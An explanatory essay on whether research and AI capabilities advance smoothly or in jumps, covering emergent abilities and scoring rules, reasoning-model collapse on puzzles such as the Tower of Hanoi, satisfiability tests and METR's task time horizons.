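Another way to measure difficulty is to count the researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the product of two numbers:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

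"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, which is roughly 35% growth a year. The paper estimates that keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then, so research productivity has fallen by the same factor. It also found similar declines in farming and medicine, and estimated that research productivity across the US economy halves about every 13 years.

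Whether ideas are getting "harder to find" depends on how progress is measured. Bloom and colleagues count each doubling of the transistors on a chip as the same amount of progress. If each added transistor counts equally instead, chip researchers have become more than 100,000 times as productive, because a doubling now adds millions of times as many transistors as it once did. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark.

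In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made a broader argument about rising difficulty, which they called the "complexity brake". They were responding to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicts that accelerating technology will bring machine intelligence far beyond human intelligence by 2045. Allen and Greaves argued that faster hardware would not be enough, because the software would need a scientific understanding of how the brain thinks. The deeper scientists look into a natural system, they argued, the more specialised knowledge and complicated theories they need, so progress in understanding should slow down.

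Kurzweil answered that the brain's design can't be as complicated as his critics suggested, because the genome that specifies it holds at most tens of millions of bytes after compression. He argued that the brain must therefore repeat the same patterns many times, and that an engineer doesn't have to copy every detail of an organ to reproduce what it does. He also denied that software improves slowly, citing a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster computers accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

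AI has since become far more capable without the theory of the brain that Allen and Greaves thought it would need. A brake on one line of research doesn't necessarily slow another that reaches the same goal. Kurzweil's planning example is a single problem with unusually good algorithms, so it may not represent software in general.

The chip figures also show that progress stayed exponential even as each doubling got harder, because the industry kept hiring researchers. With today's research productivity but only as many researchers as in the early 1970s, growth would be about 2% a year instead of 35%. On these numbers, progress continues at a steady rate only while the research effort keeps growing.

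The continuous view easily explains this rise in effort. If researchers do the easier work first, and each newcomer has more to learn before contributing, the effort required will rise even if no problem ever needs a new concept. But the discontinuous view can also explain it. Each method might take more and more effort until it stops working and a new one replaces it. The effort required in one field would then rise gradually and drop sharply with each new method, but an average over many fields and methods would look smooth.

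The history of chips fits this second description quite well. By about 2010, engineers could hardly shrink flat transistors any further because the transistors leaked too much current, so Intel switched to transistors with raised fins. Later, chipmakers adopted a new kind of ultraviolet light to print smaller patterns. These changes are hard to see in the curve of transistor counts. To tell the two views apart, researchers would have to measure the costs of each method separately and check whether they rose sharply just before the industry abandoned that method. Totals like those of Bloom and colleagues can't show this, because they combine the cost of improving an old method with the cost of finding its replacement.

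## Do AI abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

Some abilities appear suddenly in AI language models, but many of the jumps researchers first reported came from how they scored the tests. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers scale it up by adding parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and using more computing power to train it. As they do, its average prediction error, or loss, falls smoothly and predictably, but particular skills, such as arithmetic, can seem to appear all at once.

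### Abilities missing from small models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of such cases. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. In one test of short addition and multiplication problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion.

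In another test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that its basic design might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and 540 billion parameters, so a larger model was enough.

Wei and colleagues took their general idea of emergence from Anderson's essay and called these changes phase transitions. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea across several sciences, credits them with making the comparison rigorous, but they still used the term loosely. They gave no critical value that all models share, and they noted that better training data could make an ability appear in a smaller model. Learning to follow instructions seemed to require 68 billion parameters until another team achieved it in smaller models of a different design.

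### What the scoring rule explains

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring rule created many of these jumps. Under exact-match scoring, an answer earns credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets all T tokens of an answer right with probability p^T.

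| Chance of getting each token right | Whole answer right, 10 tokens | Whole answer right, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

On the 100-token task, a researcher who tested only the first and third models would see an ability appear suddenly. Quanta Magazine reports that when the three researchers gave credit for partly correct sums, scores rose gradually with model size. Small tests can also hide early progress, because a model that answers one question in 1,000 correctly has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions.

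The same effect appears in newer models. In *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, Alpay and Alakkad (2026) gave a group of recent models a task with several parts. Exact-match scores stayed near zero until one model succeeded, while partial-credit scores rose smoothly.

But the scoring rule can't create a steep climb without help. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, combine it with the usual relation between loss and computing power:

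accuracy = e^(−LT)

Here L is the avoidable part of the loss per token. Halving it takes an estimated 90 times as much training computation. At that rate, raising exact-match accuracy from 10% to 90% requires a 22-fold cut in L, and therefore about 500 million times as much computation. With longer answers, the rise happens in larger models, but computation must still grow by the same factor. If accuracy on a task rises much faster than this, the model's error on that task must be falling much faster than its average error on all text, and the scoring rule doesn't explain why.

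### Jumps that remain under other scores

Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the scoring rule explained the jumps. On six of their tasks, they found that the loss improved even among small models whose ordinary scores were near chance. They still thought this explanation was incomplete, because many of the jumps were on classification tasks, which don't require getting a long answer exactly right.

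*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the explanation on two collections of multiple-choice exam questions. Besides accuracy, it used two graded measures: the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. With four options, a model that gives each one 25% scores 0.75, and a model that gives the correct one 100% scores 0. All three measures began to improve only after the model's loss on ordinary text had fallen below a certain level.

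A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), lists other tasks where changing the measure doesn't remove the jump, including modular arithmetic and translation from the phonetic alphabet. It also objects to a standard index that researchers use to decide whether an ability is emergent. Suppose four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The index divides the total gain, 85 points, by the typical step between neighbouring models, 10 points. The result, 8.5, is below the cut-off for emergence even though the last step is 70 points. A recent textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still describes the suddenness as contested.

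### The luck of the training run

Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so a jump in ability between two sizes may partly be due to luck. Training starts from random parameter values and uses the data in a random order. A number called the seed determines both.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models to add long numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. The training examples used numbers of up to 35 digits, and the tests used 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models formed two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed, with few in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually.

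A gradual rise in the share of training runs that succeed can make the most common score jump. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs score zero. If the share of successes rises from 40% to 60%, the average score rises from 36% to 54%, but the most common score jumps from zero to 90%. Someone who trains one model of each size might see a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on the random seeds.

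Zhao and colleagues also found a real threshold, at a much smaller size. Highly successful runs first appeared, quite abruptly, when the models had three layers, but they became the majority only at larger sizes. The runs still fell into two groups when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer.

Training hundreds of large models would have cost too much, so for a more realistic test the researchers took existing models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters and randomly reset part of each one. They then retrained each model on mixtures of news and exam questions, using 80 random seeds per mixture. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored near zero. At 10%, they split into two groups, one near zero and one at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 did about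 as well as guessing or better, and the larger model reached this level at 10%. The groups differed mainly in whether the models had learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer, so this experiment provides little evidence about sudden gains in knowledge.

Their grammar experiment is closer to a change of representation. Models learned to turn statements into questions by training on examples that fit two rules. For "The dog that can swim is barking", the correct rule moves the main verb's "is" to the front, and the other rule moves the first auxiliary, "can". Three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently.

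### How a skill arrives during training

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for jumps in ability within single training runs. They used Pythia, a public family of models with copies saved throughout training, and studied five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All the models of the two largest sizes learned it, but some smaller ones never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

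The probability that a model assigned to the correct number stayed very low, then jumped between two consecutive saved copies of the model. Probability is continuous, so exact-match scoring can't explain the jump. The copies were mostly 1,000 steps apart in a 143,000-step run, so the change took less than 1% of training, although saving copies more often might reveal a gradual rise.

The jump came when the model learned which earlier tokens to use. Language models do this with attention heads, each of which assigns weights to the earlier tokens. Before the jump, the important heads spread their weights almost evenly. Afterwards, one gave most weight to the token just before the current one, and another to the matching place in the first copy of the sequence. The researchers transferred the new attention weights of up to 16 heads into the model saved just before the jump, without changing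 its parameters. That recovered most of the gain, so the attention patterns were the main thing the earlier model lacked.

These models are small and the skills simple, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether larger models learn harder skills in the same way. If they do, the loss curve could still be smooth, because a model that learns thousands of small skills at different times can improve steadily on average even though it learns each one suddenly. Similarly, one chipmaking method can replace another without the change being visible in total transistor counts.

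### Sudden learning without a jump in the problem

Baherwani and colleagues also built a task where they knew which inputs mattered. The model was given 16 random bits (zeros and ones) and had to predict 16 more. Each new bit depended on whether three particular input bits contained an odd or even number of 1s, and the model had to learn which three. Its loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time its heads learned to pick out the right inputs for another output.

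With 8 input bits, models learned every version of the task. With 32, they made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps unless each output depended on a single bit or on all of them. The number of possible combinations probably explains much of this, since there are 70 ways to choose 4 bits out of 8 but about 600 million ways to choose 16 out of 32. When the researchers pushed the attention weights towards the right bits, models almost immediately learned the 32-bit task when each output depended on 16 bits.

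The problem itself has no matching jump. Its rules are linear equations like those in XOR-SAT, so Gaussian elimination can quickly recover all of them from little more than 32 random examples. Another type of neural network learned the 16-bit version about ten times faster than the standard design for language models. The long plateau therefore comes from how a particular learner searches. When a model suddenly acquires a skill, we learn when its search succeeded, but we may learn little about how hard the problem is for a different learner.

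### One scale for models and questions

To compare models across many tests, researchers often place models and questions on a single scale of ability and difficulty. The usual method is item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and university exams. It gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the steepness of the S-shaped curve. A steep curve can make gradual progress look like a jump. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With a = 1, a model whose ability is two units above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time, and one two units below succeeds 12% of the time. Software estimates all the values together by fitting them to a large table of right and wrong answers.

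The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, applies the same formula to whole benchmarks. Each benchmark gets its own difficulty and steepness, and P is the model's score on it. The index can compare an old model with a new one even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks. Fogelson and colleagues report that the index, built by Anson Ho and others, correlates strongly with the logarithm of training computation, so each tenfold increase in computation adds roughly the same amount to a model's ability.

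A single scale assumes that a model with higher ability has a better chance on every question. The chessboard puzzles violate this assumption, because the solver that places dominoes and the person who counts colours each easily settle a board that the other can't. Whichever one we assign the higher ability, the formula will be wrong about one of the boards. An index can still be useful if most models have similar strengths, as models built by similar methods often do. But it treats a question that needs a new concept as just another question with a large difficulty value, b.

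### Does practice on easy questions help with hard ones?

If hard questions were only larger versions of easy ones, training on easy questions should help a model with hard ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues tested this in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), using six sets of questions in science, mathematics and reasoning. They estimated each question's difficulty from the answers of more than 4,300 models, using a version of the formula that gives every question the same steepness. They divided each set into ten difficulty levels, trained a model on one level at a time and tested it on the other nine.

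The scale worked well for models from a newer family that had not been used to estimate it. They did steadily worse from the easiest level to the hardest. But training on one level mostly helped with neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap between the training and test levels grew, and when it was large, some models did worse than they had without the extra training. For instance, training on the hardest questions in one reasoning set lowered scores on the easy ones. Results were similar for seven models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, although one family transferred moderately well across levels of school mathematics.

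So questions can have a consistent order of difficulty even when practice at one level doesn't carry over to another. This lack of carry-over is only weak evidence that hard questions differ in kind. Each level had about 76 to 1,200 questions, and models trained repeatedly on so few may have fitted those examples too closely. The benefit of training was also greatest near the training level, whichever level that was, so the results don't point to a fixed boundary between easy and hard questions.

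Difficulty for models was often only weakly related to difficulty for people. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with model difficulty in one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 in another. Human ratings predicted model difficulty better on competition mathematics. Epoch AI found in 2025 that publicly available models solved more than 95% of problems rated 5 or below on a ten-point scale and none of the three rated 9, though models have improved a lot since. When no model has solved a question, item response theory can place its difficulty above the abilities of the models tested, but cannot estimate how far above.

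### The same ability with and without a ceiling

The choice of measure can also determine whether progress seems to be running out. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use the same AI coding systems. One checks the code every few hours and cares about the success rate on tasks of that length, which can't exceed 100%. The other wants to hand over the longest task the systems can do with an acceptable risk of error, and the length of that task has no obvious ceiling. As the systems improve, the first engineer notices less and less improvement, while the second keeps noticing gains.

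The same test results can look bounded or unbounded, depending on the measure. When success rises from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, the score gains 9 percentage points and then 0.9. But the average number of tasks per failure goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000, a tenfold improvement at each step. Engineers call this adding "nines" of reliability.

Fogelson and colleagues use the distinction to ask whether cheap models will catch up with expensive ones. Suppose one developer's effective computing power (which includes gains from better algorithms and hardware) doubles every year, while another's grows tenfold. The gap between their models eventually shrinks towards zero on any measure with a ceiling, but it keeps growing when measured in nines. If both started level, the earlier estimate that 90 times the computation halves the error implies that the second developer's model would make about a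 twelfth as many errors as the first's after ten years, even though both might score above 99%.

A falling error rate can also hide growing harm. If a system misbehaves a tenth as often but each failure does 100 times as much harm, the expected harm rises tenfold.

None of this can show whether abilities arrive suddenly, because the mathematics assumes that performance varies smoothly with computing power. It does show that a flattening benchmark score is poor evidence that models have reached a barrier, since any score with a maximum must flatten as models approach it.

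## Do reasoning models fail at a sharp level of complexity?

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out long working, made up of what researchers call "thinking tokens", before they answer. They can go from solving a puzzle almost every time to almost never solving it when it gets only slightly larger. But the size at which they fail depends on the model, how researchers ask for the answer and what help they give the model. A steep fall in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the larger puzzle is different in kind.

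### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known evidence comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025), which tested models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers trade places in a row with one empty space. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver restacks blocks into a given order.

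| Puzzle | What N counts | Fewest moves | Accuracy near zero by about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | disks | 2^N − 1 | N = 8 or 9 (255 or 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | checkers of each colour | (N + 1)² − 1 | N = 4 (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | actor–agent pairs | roughly proportional to N | N = 3 (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | blocks | roughly proportional to N | N = 30 |

The last column is approximate because the collapse came at different sizes for different models. The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. Each model made 25 attempts at each size.

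On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, both scored zero, although the reasoning models' scores fell to zero at a larger puzzle size.

The reasoning models wrote more thinking tokens as the puzzles grew, but near the size where accuracy collapsed they began to write fewer, even though most were still well below their token limit. The decline was clearest in o3-mini and mildest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

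The number of moves doesn't explain why some puzzles were harder than others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training.

### River Crossing puzzles with no solution

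Some of the original failures were on puzzles that have no solution. River Crossing can't be solved with six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, but the first version of Apple's paper included such cases and counted them as failures. Lawsen (2025) pointed this out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing.

In its revised version, Apple keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Apple replies that the impossible cases did not create the collapse, because most models were already failing at three pairs. That is a fair answer about the models Apple tested, but a different model did much better.

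Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable river-crossing puzzles, with ten attempts at each. It had little trouble with two-seat boats, where the models Apple tested had failed. It also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. The hardest case was five pairs with a three-seat boat.

With a four-seat boat, the 100-pair puzzle takes 197 crossings but almost no planning. Two complete pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, repeatedly. Every actor is always with their own agent, so the rule about rival agents never matters. With three seats, the pairs have to split up, and at most five pairs can get across. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compare this peak in difficulty to a phase transition. The comparison is loose, but the peak does lie right next to the unsolvable sizes,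 much as random 3-SAT is hardest near its satisfiability threshold.

### Were the answers too long to write?

Lawsen also objected that the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions don't fit within the token limit. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens. For 13 disks it takes about 82,000, more than the 64,000 that Apple allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models. Apple has since removed all results above 12 disks. But accuracy had already collapsed at eight disks, where the final list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens.

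Lawsen answered that models often stop well before the limit, and quoted one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". But a model that only stopped early would leave a correct, unfinished list of moves. Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves, typically around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten.

In another test, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. They almost always succeeded, using under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. Apple replied that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one doesn't show that a model can work through the steps. Both points can be right, because a model can state the general solution and still fail to carry it out move by move.

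Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the length explanation more directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only the next few moves, then started a new request from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. It also wrote fewer tokens per request at sizes it couldn't solve, even though every request asked for the same number of moves. A tendency to avoid long answers doesn't easily explain that. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse, struggling with four or more disks. They mostly made legal moves but kept returning to earlier positions.

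Lawsen's comment also shows how one word can change a problem. The Blocks World prompt it quotes requires the *minimum* sequence of moves. Finding a reasonably short sequence takes time proportional to the number of blocks, but finding the shortest is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Apple's checker accepted any valid solution, and the prompt in the revised paper no longer requires the shortest.

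### Following a method given in advance

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested whether the models failed only because they couldn't find a method. They added the standard procedure for the Tower of Hanoi to the prompt: move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest disk, then move the rest on top of it. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. Critics answered that the models probably knew this procedure already, so the Apple team repeated the test with Checker Jumping, which seems to be less familiar to the models. The result was similar, and the team concluded that the models have trouble carrying out steps as well as finding them.

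The Checker Jumping test is weaker than it looks because the procedure in its prompt is a general backtracking search, so a model that follows it still has to find the right moves. The Tower of Hanoi procedure determines every move, but anyone following it has to keep track of many unfinished sub-tasks at once.

### A million moves without an error

An easier procedure can help a great deal. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab reported a complete solution to the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does no long reasoning.

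Each request to the model covered a single move. The prompt gave the current position, the previous move and a simple rule: alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg along in a fixed direction and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The model never had to remember a plan, because the position and the previous move determine the next one.

For each move, the system repeated the request until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, because the researchers had found that both were signs of error. If a single answer is wrong one time in 500, taking one answer per move would produce about 2,100 mistakes over the whole puzzle. If errors on repeated requests are independent, a three-vote lead reduces the chance of a wrong move to about 1 in 124 million, and the full run succeeds about 99% of the time.

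People therefore supplied the rule, the division into single moves and the method for catching errors. The experiment shows that a model can carry out a very long solution under these conditions, but not that it could have found the rule or set up the process itself. The experiment also suggests that Apple's hint failed because the two procedures require very different amounts of memory, even though they produce the same moves.

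### Cliffs in other kinds of problem

Three studies from 2026 looked for similar collapses elsewhere. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Phase Transitions*, used questions that ask what follows from a set of statements. They scored the complexity of each question as

complexity = √(weighted count of logical operators + weight × number of reasoning steps)

where the operators are terms such as "and", "not" and "for all". They tested 13 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, plus DeepSeek V3.1 and the two smallest versions of GPT-4.1. As complexity rose, accuracy typically dropped sharply over one or two ranges and ended near the one in three that guessing would give. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, collapsed above a score of 8. Larger models in the same family stayed more accurate throughout.

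"Phase transition" is again a loose term here. The threshold for random formulas gets sharper as the formulas grow, and *Logical Phase Transitions* reports nothing comparable. How sharp the drop looks also depends on how finely the researchers divide the complexity scale. A 7-billion-parameter model reasoning step by step scored 75.5% on low-complexity questions, 58.4% on medium ones and 39.4% on high ones, a nearly steady decline. These scores don't show a sudden drop, though one could occur within one of these broad bands.

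The paper argues that the limit is built into the models, because step-by-step reasoning and extra training raised accuracy without changing where the drop began. That comparison used only the 7-billion-parameter model. The elaborate score correlates with accuracy only slightly more strongly than a simple count of reasoning steps does (−0.391 before taking the square root, against −0.370). The critical ranges differ between models, so they can't depend on the questions alone.

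In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six reasoning models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine tasks. Three were Apple's puzzles and the others were SAT, Sudoku, graph colouring, Rubik's Cube, letter arithmetic and measuring water with jugs. They report that accuracy often fell by more than half once complexity passed a threshold, which differed by task, and that longer reasoning didn't reliably help.

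The paper defines a threshold as the point where accuracy falls fastest. But even a gentle decline has a steepest point, so finding one doesn't prove there was a collapse. The paper's main hypothesis predicts that genuine step-by-step reasoning will get worse gradually and pattern matching will fail abruptly, yet the paper also calculates that a small, constant error rate would produce a rapid collapse in long solutions. By that calculation, a solver that follows an algorithm with occasional slips would fail abruptly too.

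The checker for their SAT task accepts only an assignment that satisfies the formula. Above the satisfiability threshold, a fair test therefore has to use formulas known to have a solution. Otherwise it would repeat the River Crossing mistake of marking models wrong on puzzles that can't be solved.

### Pairs of nearly identical formulas

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, avoided that problem by asking models to tell satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones. They first gave 12 models random 3-SAT formulas with 75 variables, at densities on both sides of the threshold. Most models called nearly every formula satisfiable, so they scored almost 100% when there were few clauses and close to zero when there were many. This sharp drop only reflects the change in the correct answer from satisfiable to unsatisfiable.

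The researchers then paired unsatisfiable formulas with satisfiable versions made by a small edit, such as adding or removing one "not". A model got credit only if it judged both formulas correctly. Always answering "satisfiable" scores zero on this test, and tossing a coin scores 25% on average.

The models did well on formulas with 5 to 10 variables, and their scores fell as the formulas grew. Most non-reasoning models scored below 20% at 25 variables. GPT-5 scored 79% at 25 and 35% at 50, but only about a fifth of its runs at 50 finished within the time limit. The paper describes the decline as smooth, but it tested no sizes between 10 and 25 variables, so it could easily have missed a steep drop there.

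The models also showed no sign of the easy-hard-easy pattern that ordinary solvers show around the threshold. This is weak evidence, because the researchers measured effort by asking each model how many times it had guessed and backtracked, and the model's answer may not match any search it carried out.

The comparison with 2-SAT is more informative. GPT-5 still did well on 2-SAT pairs with 50 variables, while Claude Opus 4 got much worse as the formulas grew. So at least for GPT-5, the third literal in each clause mattered, as we would expect from complexity theory.

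### Where does the cliff come from?

The failures have several causes. The test was flawed for River Crossing with six or more pairs and for the Tower of Hanoi above 12 disks. In 3-SAT, the problem itself probably contributes to the failures. But the Tower of Hanoi doesn't become a different kind of problem at eight disks, since the same short rule solves every size.

Compounding errors explain part of the Tower of Hanoi results. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so, if every move has the same small chance of error, roughly squares the success rate. A success rate of 90% would fall to 81%, 66%, 43%, 19% and 3% over the next five disks. DeepSeek-R1 scored 18.2% with eight disks and about zero with nine, which fits this pattern.

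Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than a constant error rate per move would predict. If its nearly perfect score with five disks was 95%, a constant rate would give 66% with eight, but its accuracy there was near zero. It also made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with ten. It seems to have made more errors per move on larger puzzles, so the greater number of moves can't be the only reason it failed, and how it handles larger puzzles must also matter.

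A better test would vary the length of the solution and the size of the puzzle separately. Researchers could take 31 moves from the middle of the solutions for 5, 8 and 12 disks, give a model the starting and ending positions, and ask for the moves between them. If accuracy is the same for all three, longer solutions probably fail because errors add up. If accuracy falls as disks are added, the model has trouble with larger positions even when the answer is short. Asking for the same moves one at a time would show how much the output format matters. Researchers could also repeat the test on several models, since a sharp drop in accuracy caused by the problem itself should appear at a similar size in all of them.

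The newest models in these studies date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Those models probably fail at different problem sizes, but only new tests could show whether accuracy still drops as steeply.

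## Is a long task only a chain of short ones?

A long task is only partly a chain of short ones. An AI model has more chances to make a mistake on a long task, and that alone would make it harder than a short one. But a model may succeed every time at one task that takes a skilled person two hours and fail every time at another, so the number of steps can't be the whole explanation. This matters for forecasting because the best-known measure of AI progress is the length of task that models can complete. Forecasters disagree about whether each doubling of that length should be easier than the last.

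### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, calls this measure the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it should complete about half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not the model.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster. METR paid experts to attempt most of the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. Each model then made about eight attempts at each task, which a computer marked as passes or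 failures. To these results the researchers fitted the curve

P = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, β sets the steepness, and σ is the S-shaped function from item response theory. The difference from that theory is that difficulty is simply the logarithm of human time, whereas exam researchers estimate it from the answers.

On this measure, GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019 and OpenAI's o3 had one of 110 minutes in 2025. The horizon of the best models doubled about every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter but grew at almost the same rate.

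A two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do any two hours of an employee's work. The experts METR timed were new to each task, as a freelancer would be. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. Horizons also depend heavily on the subject. According to Epoch AI, Tamay Besiroglu calculated that a similar analysis would have given chess programs of the early 1990s horizons of hours or even days.

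### Why the test suite limits the measurement

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, the longest of any model at the time, with a confidence interval from about 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs both tasks a model can solve and tasks it can't, and was running out of tasks that models couldn't solve. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a Planned Obsolescence post by a METR staff member, reports that 19 software tasks in the suite take people more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once.

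METR (2026) shows that results near the top of the range depend a lot on choices in the analysis. The suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public cut the Opus 4.6 horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. In another check, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon then fell from 12 hours to 9, even though it now passed more tasks. The few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope gently, and without them it could drop more steeply and cross 50% sooner.

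Many of the task lengths are also rough. Only about 80% of researchers' estimates of how long a task would take a person are within a factor of four of the true time. With errors that large, the longest tasks are probably shorter than estimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. METR also explains there why it doesn't report horizons at 99% success. Measuring those would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

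METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially. The models did worse where the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

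### The chain model

Suppose that, as with exact-match scoring, a single mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, then completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ = 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the 50% horizon in steps:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

A model that gets 99% of steps right has a horizon of 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has a horizon of 693. When the error rate is small, the horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

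Accuracy on a single step can't exceed 100%, but the horizon has no upper limit. If developers halve the error rate in seven months, accuracy rises only from 99% to 99.5%, but the horizon doubles, which is the pace METR found. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to defend spending on larger models. They also test whether real models behave like the chain.

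One experiment used a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. On each turn it is given one word and must add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models tested, which had 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best of them had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% on every turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

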